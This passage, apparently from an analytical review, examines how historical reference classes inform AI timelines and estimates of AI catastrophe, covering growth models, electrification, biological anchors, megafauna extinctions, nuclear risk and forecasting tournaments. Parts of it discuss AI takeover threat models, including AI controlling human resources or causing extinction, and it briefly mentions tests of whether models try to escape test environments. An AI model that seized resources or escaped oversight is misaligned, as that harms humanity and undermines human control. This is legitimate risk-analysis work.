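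World output accelerated over 10,000 years, while income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. Davidson (2021) offers an explanation for both trends in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* For most of those 10,000 years, extra output supported extra people, who produced more output and more ideas. Then people in rich countries started having fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the feedback loop. AI that could replace human workers would restore it, because an economy can build more machines whenever it has the money. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century, defined as more than 30% a year, at 10% or higher. He also put the chance that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100 at 25% or higher.

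If this explanation is right, the past century's steady growth is poor evidence against explosive growth after AI arrives. But the long acceleration is then equally poor evidence about when AI will arrive, because the cause of that acceleration no longer operates. The history of growth is more useful for estimating how AI would affect the economy than when it will arrive.

Even that use is open to dispute. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the models depend on a "knife edge". Suppose machines do all the work and output is A × K^α, where K is capital and A is the level of technology. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate:

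s × A × K^(α − 1)

Growth accelerates without limit if α is above 1 and eventually slows if α is even slightly below 1, but the slowdown can take a long time. If α is 0.9, a tenfold increase in capital reduces the growth rate by only 21%, so an economy that started at 30% would still be growing at 24%. The assumption that machines do all the work matters more, since a few essential jobs that only people can do might hold back everything else.

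### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Transformative AI has to change the world, so a forecast of its arrival must cover both the time to invent the technology and the time to put it to use. The history of electricity is mostly evidence about the second. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories changed between 1880 and 1930. A steam engine drove long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines to suit the work. The switch saved energy, but Devine considers the increase in output from the same capital and labour more important.

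Steam took even longer. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's effect on British productivity came only after 1830, more than a century after the first commercial engine. The industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and workers had to move into factories before steam could have its full effect.

How long electricity took depends on what is measured. Davidson's list of research successes gives 80 years for electrification, while Devine's account of the factories covers 50 years. Sarma and colleagues put the delay before productivity gains at two to four decades. Forecasters who expect AI to be "as slow as electricity" can therefore make predictions that differ by half a century.

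In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for AI's arrival and expect its economic and social effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades". They divide the process into four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Progress at one stage may do little for the next. For example, Narayanan notes in slides about the essay that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Adaptation can be slower than any of the engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

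Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect AI's abilities to stop improving, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change how people judge their view. A forecaster could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues do, add the two to four decades that electricity took, and predict the main economic gains for 2047 to 2067. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two views like this may produce an inconsistent forecast. Adding the two periods makes sense only if very capable AI can't do much of the adapting itself, which the two sides disagree about.

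People who expect a shorter delay usually cite how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users, and that the total had only doubled a year later. People's habits changed more slowly than access spread. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

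ChatGPT's growth picked up after a slow period, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But use at work is still limited. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily. Narayanan's slides, which are older, estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5–3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. These two ranges are consistent with AI raising output by a quarter in the hours when people use it, so the total effect is small mainly because people use it for so little of the day.

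The economy as a whole also looks ordinary so far. The journalist Derek Thompson observes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages for radiologists were still growing, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Thompson thinks this fits the normal-technology view well, and it does, but it also fits the view that AI will change the economy little until it can automate research, and then change it quickly. Both sides would have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, so seeing one is little evidence for either view over the other.

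*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the labour market may change slowly up to 2035, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same class as electricity, because a technology can spread gradually and still differ from earlier ones in what it can do. This seems logically right.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity until everybody had one. The dynamo kept raising it because people went on finding new uses for electric power. The microscope raised it by making research more productive. They see features of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, but expect it to spread slowly through the economy. If AI raises productivity mainly through research, as the microscope did, electrification is a poor guide to how fast the technology will improve, even if it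 remains a good guide to how fast an organization such as an insurance company will change its procedures.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would avoid the delay, because better technical design doesn't remove obstacles such as regulation. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is a large concession, since people with short timelines expect AI to achieve it.

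### Brains and evolution

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, and gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

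The estimate depends heavily on which biological process a forecaster uses. Davidson gives the main quantities. If the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second, it does 10^24 in a person's first 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra put the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history at 10^41 calculations. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, cost around $4.6 million and took about 3 × 10^23 calculations, which was already close to the 30-year figure.

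The two biological figures differ by a factor of 10^17. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, or tenfold every eight years. At that rate, a fixed budget that could afford the smaller figure would take 17 × 8 = 136 years to afford the larger one. Larger budgets and better algorithms would shorten that time, but the choice of a childhood or the whole of evolution as the comparison can still move a predicted date by decades. Cotra dealt with this by spreading her probability over several biological comparisons, and critics have called her weights arbitrary.

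The same comparisons can have the opposite effect in another model. In Davidson's framework, the human lifetime comparison gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 and the evolution comparison gave 18%, even though evolution implies a far larger computing requirement. He had paired evolution with the assumption that serious attempts at AGI became possible only when computers could run something comparable to a brain, so decades of earlier failure did not count against AGI.

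In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach, arguing that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed is no guide to what engineers will need. Defenders of the report replied that the biological figures can still set rough limits, because engineers are unlikely to need more computation than a blind process that took hundreds of millions of years. Such a limit is more useful for ruling out very late dates than for choosing among early ones. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median about ten years earlier, to 2040. The shortest timelines of late 2026 rely mainly on measurements of AI systems and hardly at all on biology.

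### The forecasts side by side

Cotra gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, while Davidson gives AGI a 20% chance. The gap comes largely from Cotra's use of estimates of how much computation AI needs, most of which Davidson set aside. The forecasts also have different targets. Davidson's AGI only has to exist, whereas Cotra's transformative AI has to make the world economy grow about ten times faster than usual. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because Cotra's more demanding target has the higher probability. AI short of Davidson's AGI might meet Cotra's target, but that would be surprising.

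The other forecasts can't be compared even in that way. Hanson and Roodman predict faster growth from any cause, so AI could arrive without confirming their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predict how long AI's effects will take, and their forecast fits almost any date of invention.

| Comparison | Quantity forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals (Davidson) | AI that matches humans at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%); 20% by 2100 |
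| The same formula from the end of 2026, counting calendar years only | The same | 14%, 5% or 2% by 2046, for f = 1/50, 1/300 or 1/1000 |
| Hunting, farming and industry (Hanson) | A new period of much faster economic growth, from any cause | Within about 50 to 100 years of 1998 |
| Accelerating growth over millennia (Roodman) | Infinite output in the model, from any cause | 50% by 2047 |
| The same model, adjusted to 2% growth in 2020 | World growth of 30% a year | Median of 2110 or later, against 2043 without the adjustment |
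| Electricity and other general-purpose technologies (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Time for AI to transform the economy and society | Decades, with no date for the invention |
| Human brains and evolution (Cotra) | AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year | About 50% by 2050; about 80% by 2100 |

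## Historical comparisons behind predictions of AI catastrophe

People who estimate how likely transformative AI is to end badly use different historical comparisons from those used to predict when it will arrive, including extinctions, wars, epidemics and warnings of disasters that didn't happen. Freitas-Groff compiled a survey of reference classes that won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest. At the time, he knew of no earlier attempt to turn such comparisons into probabilities.

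He looked for sets of events that would plausibly have seemed, in advance, to include the arrival of superhuman AI. For each set, he measured how often the event leads to extinction, what share of the available resources the newcomer ends up controlling, or both. Neither measure quite matches existential catastrophe, because people could survive but permanently lose control, and AI could control most of the world's resources and still do what people tell it.

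Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the emergence of unusually intelligent species, then to other known threats of extinction, and far less to everything else. Within a class he started from equal weights, reduced them for measures that largely repeat one another, and sometimes adjusted them by intuition. These are his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | Quantity measured | Lowest and highest figure | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
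|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and germ warfare | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
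| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| New intelligent species | Share of resources controlled | Almost 0 to 50% | 5.99% | 0.014% |
| States and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| Earlier major inventions | Chance of transforming the world | 1.25% to 17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |

Some of these classes are much weaker than others. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but the chance that a defect in meat kills someone is about two in ten billion, and it isn't clear which kind of defect an AI catastrophe would resemble. Freitas-Groff tried to fit statistical curves to the deaths in a database of AI incidents, but none fitted. He also suspects that the figure for known threats is too low, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors.

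The row for states and companies treats organisations as minds more capable than any of their members. One of its measures is the share of people who are citizens of a state, which is 99.9%. If the measures are weighted equally, removing this one would lower the geometric average of the shares these organisations eventually control from about 60% to about a third. Being a citizen is also very different from being a resource that the state has taken over.

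Freitas-Groff's estimates depend on how he combines and interprets the classes. They range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of human resources that AI will control. In replies to readers, he explains that the second range is his estimate of how much of the future will depend on what AI does, which may include doing what people want. His own guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over roughly 10% of the future.

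A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is wide enough for reference class tennis, in which each side answers one class with another that favours its own conclusion. But the whole range is below one half, and the only class that gives a chance of extinction well above that is the loss of large animals after humans arrived. Anyone who thinks doom is likely on historical grounds must therefore be relying mainly on that class.

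### One species, eight or 450

About half of all large animal species died out in the millennia after humans reached them. If humans are the only unusually intelligent species ever to appear, the average species in that class has wiped out 50% of large animal species. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have not wiped out any species, so the average for great ape species is 50%/8 = 6.25%. The average across the roughly 450 primate species is 0.11%.

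Taking just these three figures with equal weights, the two kinds of average are:

arithmetic: (50% + 6.25% + 0.11%) / 3 ≈ 18.8%

geometric, using odds: (1 × 0.067 × 0.0011)^(1/3) ≈ 0.042, or about 4.0%

The full list also includes island birds that died out after people introduced predators, and some of its figures are tiny, so the gap widens to 6.69% against 0.524%. Over all the extinction classes together it is 3.75% against 0.03%, a difference of more than a hundredfold with the same data. (A single zero would drag a geometric average down to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure. That is how the geometric average for AI systems so far came out above the arithmetic one.)

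The better average depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. If one of the classes is the right guide, and each class is weighted by the chance that it is the right one, probability theory requires the arithmetic average. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the view that AI will be to people what people were to the mammoth, and accepts the 50% rate in that case, can't end up below 5%, however small the other figures are. Geometric averaging makes more sense for several noisy estimates of the same quantity. The record of the average primate isn't a noisy measurement of what humans did, so the arithmetic result of 6.69% is easier to defend than the geometric result of 0.524%. The arithmetic result depends almost entirely on how much weight the mammoth comparison gets.

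The estimated risk also depends on how fast AI acts. Humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the large animals, and an AI working at that pace would do almost nothing in fifty years. Freitas-Groff therefore also measured time in computations instead of years. Using Cotra's brain-based forecasts, he estimated a 25% chance that AI would match, within its first ten years, all the thinking humans had done up to those extinctions. The arithmetic average is 1.64% for the first ten years and 6.69% for the first fifty. This estimate, though based on prehistoric extinctions, therefore relies on a forecast of how much computing power will be available.

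### What killed the large animals

The megafauna extinctions are relevant to AI only if humans were responsible for them. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that they were. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived. Relatives of the elephant had lived in North America for 16 million years, through many ice ages as severe as the last one, and then vanished after people came. The losses started about 60,000 years ago in Australia but only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated losses always come around or after the arrival of modern humans. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical climates, where the end of the ice age should have hurt them least. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans,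 not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) had already found the same link in a country-by-country analysis.

Not everybody accepts this. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, mentions two recent and sophisticated modelling studies, one of which attributed the extinctions to climate and the other to humans. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks*, a 2026 paper, calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. Direct evidence is also patchy, and archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) argues that a kangaroo bone that earlier researchers took as a sign of butchery was probably already a fossil when somebody cut it. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain without people. A forecaster who gives humans an 80% chance of being the main cause should lower the rate by about a fifth, a small correction compared with the effect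 of choosing between one species and 450.

It is much harder to say which human trait caused the extinctions. The usual answer is intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's short version of the argument: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." But Carlsmith has also pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Earlier kinds of human also hunted large animals successfully without causing nearly as many extinctions. Svenning and colleagues suggest that modern humans differed in their numbers and culture.

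Writers disagree about what human success implies for AI if culture was its main cause. Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that people owe their success to knowledge that builds up over generations, and that an AI with nothing but processing power is unlikely to outcompete them. This argument is weaker now that AI systems learn from most of what people have written. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees was a step from zero to one and so can't happen again. That may be true, but a smaller advantage can be enough for conquest. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had language, cities and accumulated knowledge, but the Spanish conquered the Aztecs with an advantage only of degree and a great deal of help from smallpox.

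How new humans were to the animals seems to have mattered as well. According to Our World in Data, Africa lost only 21% of its large mammals and Eurasia 35%, and animals in both places had lived alongside humans or their relatives for a long time. Australia lost every land species above 50 kilograms. A forecaster could conclude that AI is most dangerous if it arrives suddenly, and that people who meet gradually stronger systems will have time to adjust. But the African animals adjusted by evolving over hundreds of thousands of years, so judging whether governments can adjust to AI in ten years requires evidence about governments.

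Large animals were also vulnerable because they breed slowly, as Nautilus' *What Happened to Ancient Megafauna* explains, so even a little hunting can have a large effect. Suppose a population can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 3%. It then shrinks by 1% a year, and 100,000 animals fall to one after about 1,150 years. No hunter would notice the decline within a lifetime. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, which looks like slow attrition that nobody planned. People today track their own population and would notice such a decline, but that would help only if they could still do something about it.

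One objection to this comparison is that hunters killed the animals for food, which AI doesn't need. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting is one case of a wider pattern, in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. This generalisation is reasonable, but it is a theory about AI's motives that evidence from the animals' bones can't confirm or refute.

There is some evidence that motives matter more than ability. The number of European bison has grown by more than 16,000% since the 1960s, and wolves, beavers and deer have multiplied too, largely because Europeans became more willing to live with them, though they were no less able to kill them. Cardini argues more generally that humans are not fated to be destructive, because culture can change quickly, and for the better, while genes change slowly. For AI, the comparison with human arrival is therefore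 good evidence that a more capable party can destroy a weaker one without meaning to, but poor evidence about how often it will. Mammoths had no influence over human motives, whereas developers are at least trying to shape AI's.

Some animal lineages survived under human control instead of going extinct. The aurochs died out in the wild, but its domesticated descendants, the world's cattle, are numerous. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that AI control is much more likely than extinction.

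A reader of Freitas-Groff's survey proposed a closer comparison, with the Neanderthals and other human species that modern humans displaced, since people and AI may compete for the same resources more directly than people and elephants did. Freitas-Groff concluded that perhaps one of about 18 human species, or roughly 6%, had died out because of ours. He left this comparison out because the evidence was too unclear. Climate may explain most of the extinctions, and some species interbred with modern humans instead of dying out. But all of the species except ours are gone, so the share that died out because of us could be anywhere from almost none to almost all, depending on what caused each loss.

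### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, found it irritating and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells the story as a warning against trusting experts who dismiss superhuman AI.

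People remember Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because it was so wrong. The physicist Homi Bhabha was wrong in the other direction when he predicted in 1955 that fusion would be controlled within two decades, but hardly anyone mentions his prediction. To judge how reliable expert dismissals are, a forecaster would need a list of confident dismissals and confident promises compiled without knowledge of how they turned out. Rutherford was also right about the methods he knew. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but not the right element, and he couldn't have built anything until others discovered fission five years later.

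The record since 1945 is just as ambiguous. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff uses for inventions, that record implies a 0.5/82 ≈ 0.6% chance of nuclear war in the next year and about a 28% chance by 2100. Someone who believes deterrence works can reply that the true risk is far lower. We can't tell from the record whether this is right, because even with a 1% risk every year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been 0.99^81 ≈ 44%.

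Freitas-Groff uses a published estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 2 million chance per year of causing human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. This is compatible with a 0.6% annual chance of a nuclear war of any size only if about one such war in 12,000 would permanently end civilisation. That ratio is entirely theoretical, because nuclear powers have never used the weapons against each other in a war.

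Near misses seem to offer more information, but one reader will conclude from them that the world survived by luck, and another that safeguards and sensible people did their job every time. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under harassment by American ships is said to have wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, to have talked him out of it, though accounts of what happened on board differ.

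Counting the incidents alone barely changes the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that there were ten. The same prior gives each new incident a 0.5/11 ≈ 4.5% chance of leading to war. With ten incidents in 81 years, the annual risk is 4.5% × 10/81 ≈ 0.56%, practically the same as before. Near misses change the estimate only if we know how close each one came to war, for example whether Petrov's superiors would have launched based on his report, and historians disagree about those details.

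Forecasters who apply this history to AI can therefore conclude either that people can live with a dangerous technology for generations or that they have been lucky so far. Both conclusions assume that the danger lies in a decision to use the weapon, and that a human can refuse to use it.

### Records that only survivors can read

People who look back will always find a past without human extinction, whether extinction was unlikely or they were lucky. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1983, for example, nobody would be alive to calculate the base rate of extinction.

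Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 has been 1% or practically zero. If she treats survival as ordinary evidence, it has a 44% probability under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second, so her belief in the higher risk falls from 50% to 31%. If she reasons instead that she could only have found herself in a world that survived, she was certain to observe survival under both hypotheses, and she stays at 50%.

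Philosophers disagree about which is right. In John Leslie's well-known example, a man faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. He couldn't have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence of safety, even though only survivors can consider it.

The problem is smaller for nuclear weapons than it sounds. A nuclear war that killed a hundred million people would have left billions of survivors to record it, so we can trust the record that no such war has happened. Freitas-Groff also thinks the distortion is slight for recent man-made threats and more serious for natural ones, which could have killed off potential observers at any time over hundreds of thousands of years. It matters most for claims like "no invention has ever wiped us out", because nobody would have survived such an event to record it.

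### Where the record is richer

Epidemics have killed very large numbers of people several times, and survivors recorded them. If forecasters disagree about AI because it lacks precedents, they should agree more about pandemics. Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) can be used to check this. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Bridget Williams wrote with the tournament's organisers, describes the results.

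The forecasting teams looked up how often a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on the period and on which medieval death tolls they believed. The most common estimates were 0.3% to 0.35%, which several teams noted implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The full range would give roughly 8% to 32%. COVID-19 doesn't count as such an event, because the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population.

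Most forecasters then went well below the base rate for natural diseases, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene. One team added that some of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that a connected world has few such populations left. The median forecasts were:

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
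| Natural disease kills over 1% of people | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Engineered disease kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Natural disease kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 1.2 |
| Engineered disease kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Natural disease causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Engineered disease causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

These forecasts are limited evidence that historical precedents bring the groups closer together. The groups nearly agree about natural catastrophes and differ a hundredfold on extinction from an engineered disease, which has no precedent. But they differ more on a natural disease that kills over 1%, the event with the most precedents, than on the rarer one that kills 10%. The forecasters had also spent months discussing natural catastrophes, while the organisers asked about engineered diseases only in separate surveys because they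 worried that a discussion might give somebody harmful ideas. The expert medians in the last four rows come from just seven people. Bridget Williams and her colleagues say that the experts probably worry more than most people in biosecurity, since the organisers recruited some of them through groups concerned with existential risk.

The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than a thousand people by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 0.68. The experts also expected fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. The groups therefore agreed fairly well about events that resemble past ones, yet the experts gave extinction a probability a hundred times higher. Their disagreement about extinction can't come mainly from different readings of the historical record. The experts may have been thinking of a route to disaster that the questions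 left out, such as an AI that releases a disease, or they may never have connected their overall estimates with their more specific ones.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold in their estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI, a much smaller gap than for engineered diseases. A long history of epidemics evidently doesn't guarantee that forecasters agree about the worst case.

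Even the base rate for engineered diseases depended on what people counted. Most forecasters included only confirmed attacks that had killed enough people, which usually gave a rate of zero. Others wanted to include failed attempts, suspected attacks or near misses. Forecasters who use nuclear history to think about AI face the same choice. In both cases, it is hard to decide what to count without already having a view about how dangerous the incidents were.

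### Warnings, heeded and unheeded

People also compare AI with COVID-19 to predict how governments will respond to a threat. By late February 2020, estimates suggested that each infected person would infect two or three others, and cases were appearing in dozens of countries, but most Western governments had done little. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay, blames a failure of imagination. According to the essay, the officials in charge of America's emergency stockpile could easily picture another anthrax attack, because they remembered the one in 2001, but had never lived through a serious pandemic. Governments with recent experience reacted faster. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, was screening passengers from Wuhan before the end of 2019.

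The later response to COVID-19 supports a different prediction. Within a few weeks in March 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders on a scale that almost nobody had thought politically possible, and Britain approved a vaccine before the end of the year. This suggests that governments ignore exponential growth until people are visibly dying, and then act drastically. That pattern is reassuring about AI only if the early harm is visible and leaves enough time to respond. Governments could still recover from their slow start on COVID-19 because it killed well under 1% of the people it infected in most countries.

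Anyone who cites ignored warnings should also count the warnings that turned out to be wrong. In 1976, after an influenza outbreak at an army base, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. Politicians who remembered this had a reason other than lack of imagination to hesitate over Covid-19 in 2020.

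The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the failed alarm people most often mention in connection with AI. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Engineers who did the repairs say their work is the reason. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few failures. But those countries relied less on old software, and they used many products that others had already fixed. The danger was probably real in some systems and exaggerated in others.

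Ozone depletion is a clearer example of a predicted disaster that people prevented. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and aerosol gases would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Someone who lists ozone depletion among the environmental disasters that never happened has misread the evidence.

The treatment of such cases can change a base rate a great deal. Suppose there have been 20 alarms about new technologies, none followed by disaster, and that people took serious action in 12 cases (all these numbers are invented). With the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the chance that the next alarm leads to disaster if nobody acts is:

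counting all 20 as false alarms: 0.5 / 21 ≈ 2.4%

counting only the 8 that people ignored: 0.5 / 9 ≈ 5.6%

counting all 20, and judging that action prevented 4 disasters: 4.5 / 21 ≈ 21%

A list of disasters can mislead as easily as a list of false alarms. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes thirteen ways in which superhuman AI could go wrong and, for each, gives cases in which something similar has already caused serious harm. These cases are a good answer to people who call such dangers pure fantasy, but they don't show how likely any of the dangers is, because the essay collects cases where harm occurred and leaves out the occasions when the same thing might have gone wrong and didn't.

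Telling a false alarm from a prevented disaster requires knowing what would have happened without the response. For ozone, scientists can work out most of this from atmospheric chemistry, and for Y2K, engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see whether it failed. AI laboratories can run similar tests on a small scale, such as checking whether a model tries to escape from a test environment with deliberately weakened security. But these tests show only how current models behave, and the warnings are mostly about future models.

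## What tournaments and expert panels show

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked several hundred experts and superforecasters for predictions about AI and the reasons behind them. These reasons show which historical episodes participants cite, but they are much weaker evidence of how those episodes affect forecasts, because participants chose their own comparisons. The institute didn't assign episodes at random in its 2022 tournament, its 2023 follow-up or its continuing expert panel. Ghilani and colleagues did assign episodes at random and found a very small effect, but their participants were forecasting international politics.

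Studies without random assignment can still provide some evidence of how historical comparisons affect forecasts. Forecasters occasionally change an estimate because they learned something new about a historical case. They can also say what they would believe if events did not follow the pattern they rely on, which gives some idea of how much their forecasts depend on it.

### The 2022 tournament

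The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts in teams. Each team summarised its arguments in writing, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute scored questions beyond 2030 by how closely each forecaster predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters.

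These are the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
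| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The ratio for extinction falls from 200 to about 8 as the period gets longer, so the groups disagree partly about how soon AI could cause extinction.

Precedent alone can't explain superforecasters' estimates of the risks from AI and nuclear weapons. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), which is consistent with the past use of nuclear weapons in war. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), although AI has no comparable record of mass killing.

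When the teams did turn to history, they often used the history of AI itself. Several pointed out that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. One named the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred "on the side of extreme optimism". Forecasters who expected faster progress pointed instead to what researchers had built. One thought that most researchers ten years earlier would have given very low odds to the language and image models of 2022. Because 78 years remained until 2100, some looked at the improvement in data processing over the previous 78 years and argued that even a fraction of that improvement would be enough to transform AI. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, others objected that the optimists were anchoring on the recent past and neglecting the longer view.

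The two sides mostly used the same history but disagreed about which part of it was informative. Both also compared how an AI might treat people with how people treat animals. One team argued that an AI would have as little reason to exterminate remote communities in Papua New Guinea as people have to exterminate the world's raccoons. Another suggested that an AI might see people as ants, a nuisance but easily dealt with.

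The institute's wording also made a large difference to the forecasts. The tournament asked when a single AI system would pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The median answer was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Superforecasters also gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to be able to replace human labour or to transform the world as deeply.

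In that survey, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would before 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some people contradicted themselves. The superforecasters' medians were inconsistent in the same way, but by less, at 3.8% and 3%. Since the experts' answers about the same event differed threefold in the wrong direction, a modest difference between people who cite different historical episodes may not mean much.

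The survey also offers a rough test of whether timing explains the disagreement about extinction. Among respondents, the median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, a ninefold gap. When the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070, the median forecasts for extinction were 1% and 6%. When it asked them to assume a year of growth above 15% by 2070, they were 1% and 3%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. Still, the gap shrinks to sixfold or threefold when both groups assume that powerful AI arrives, which suggests that timing explains an important part of the disagreement but not all of it.

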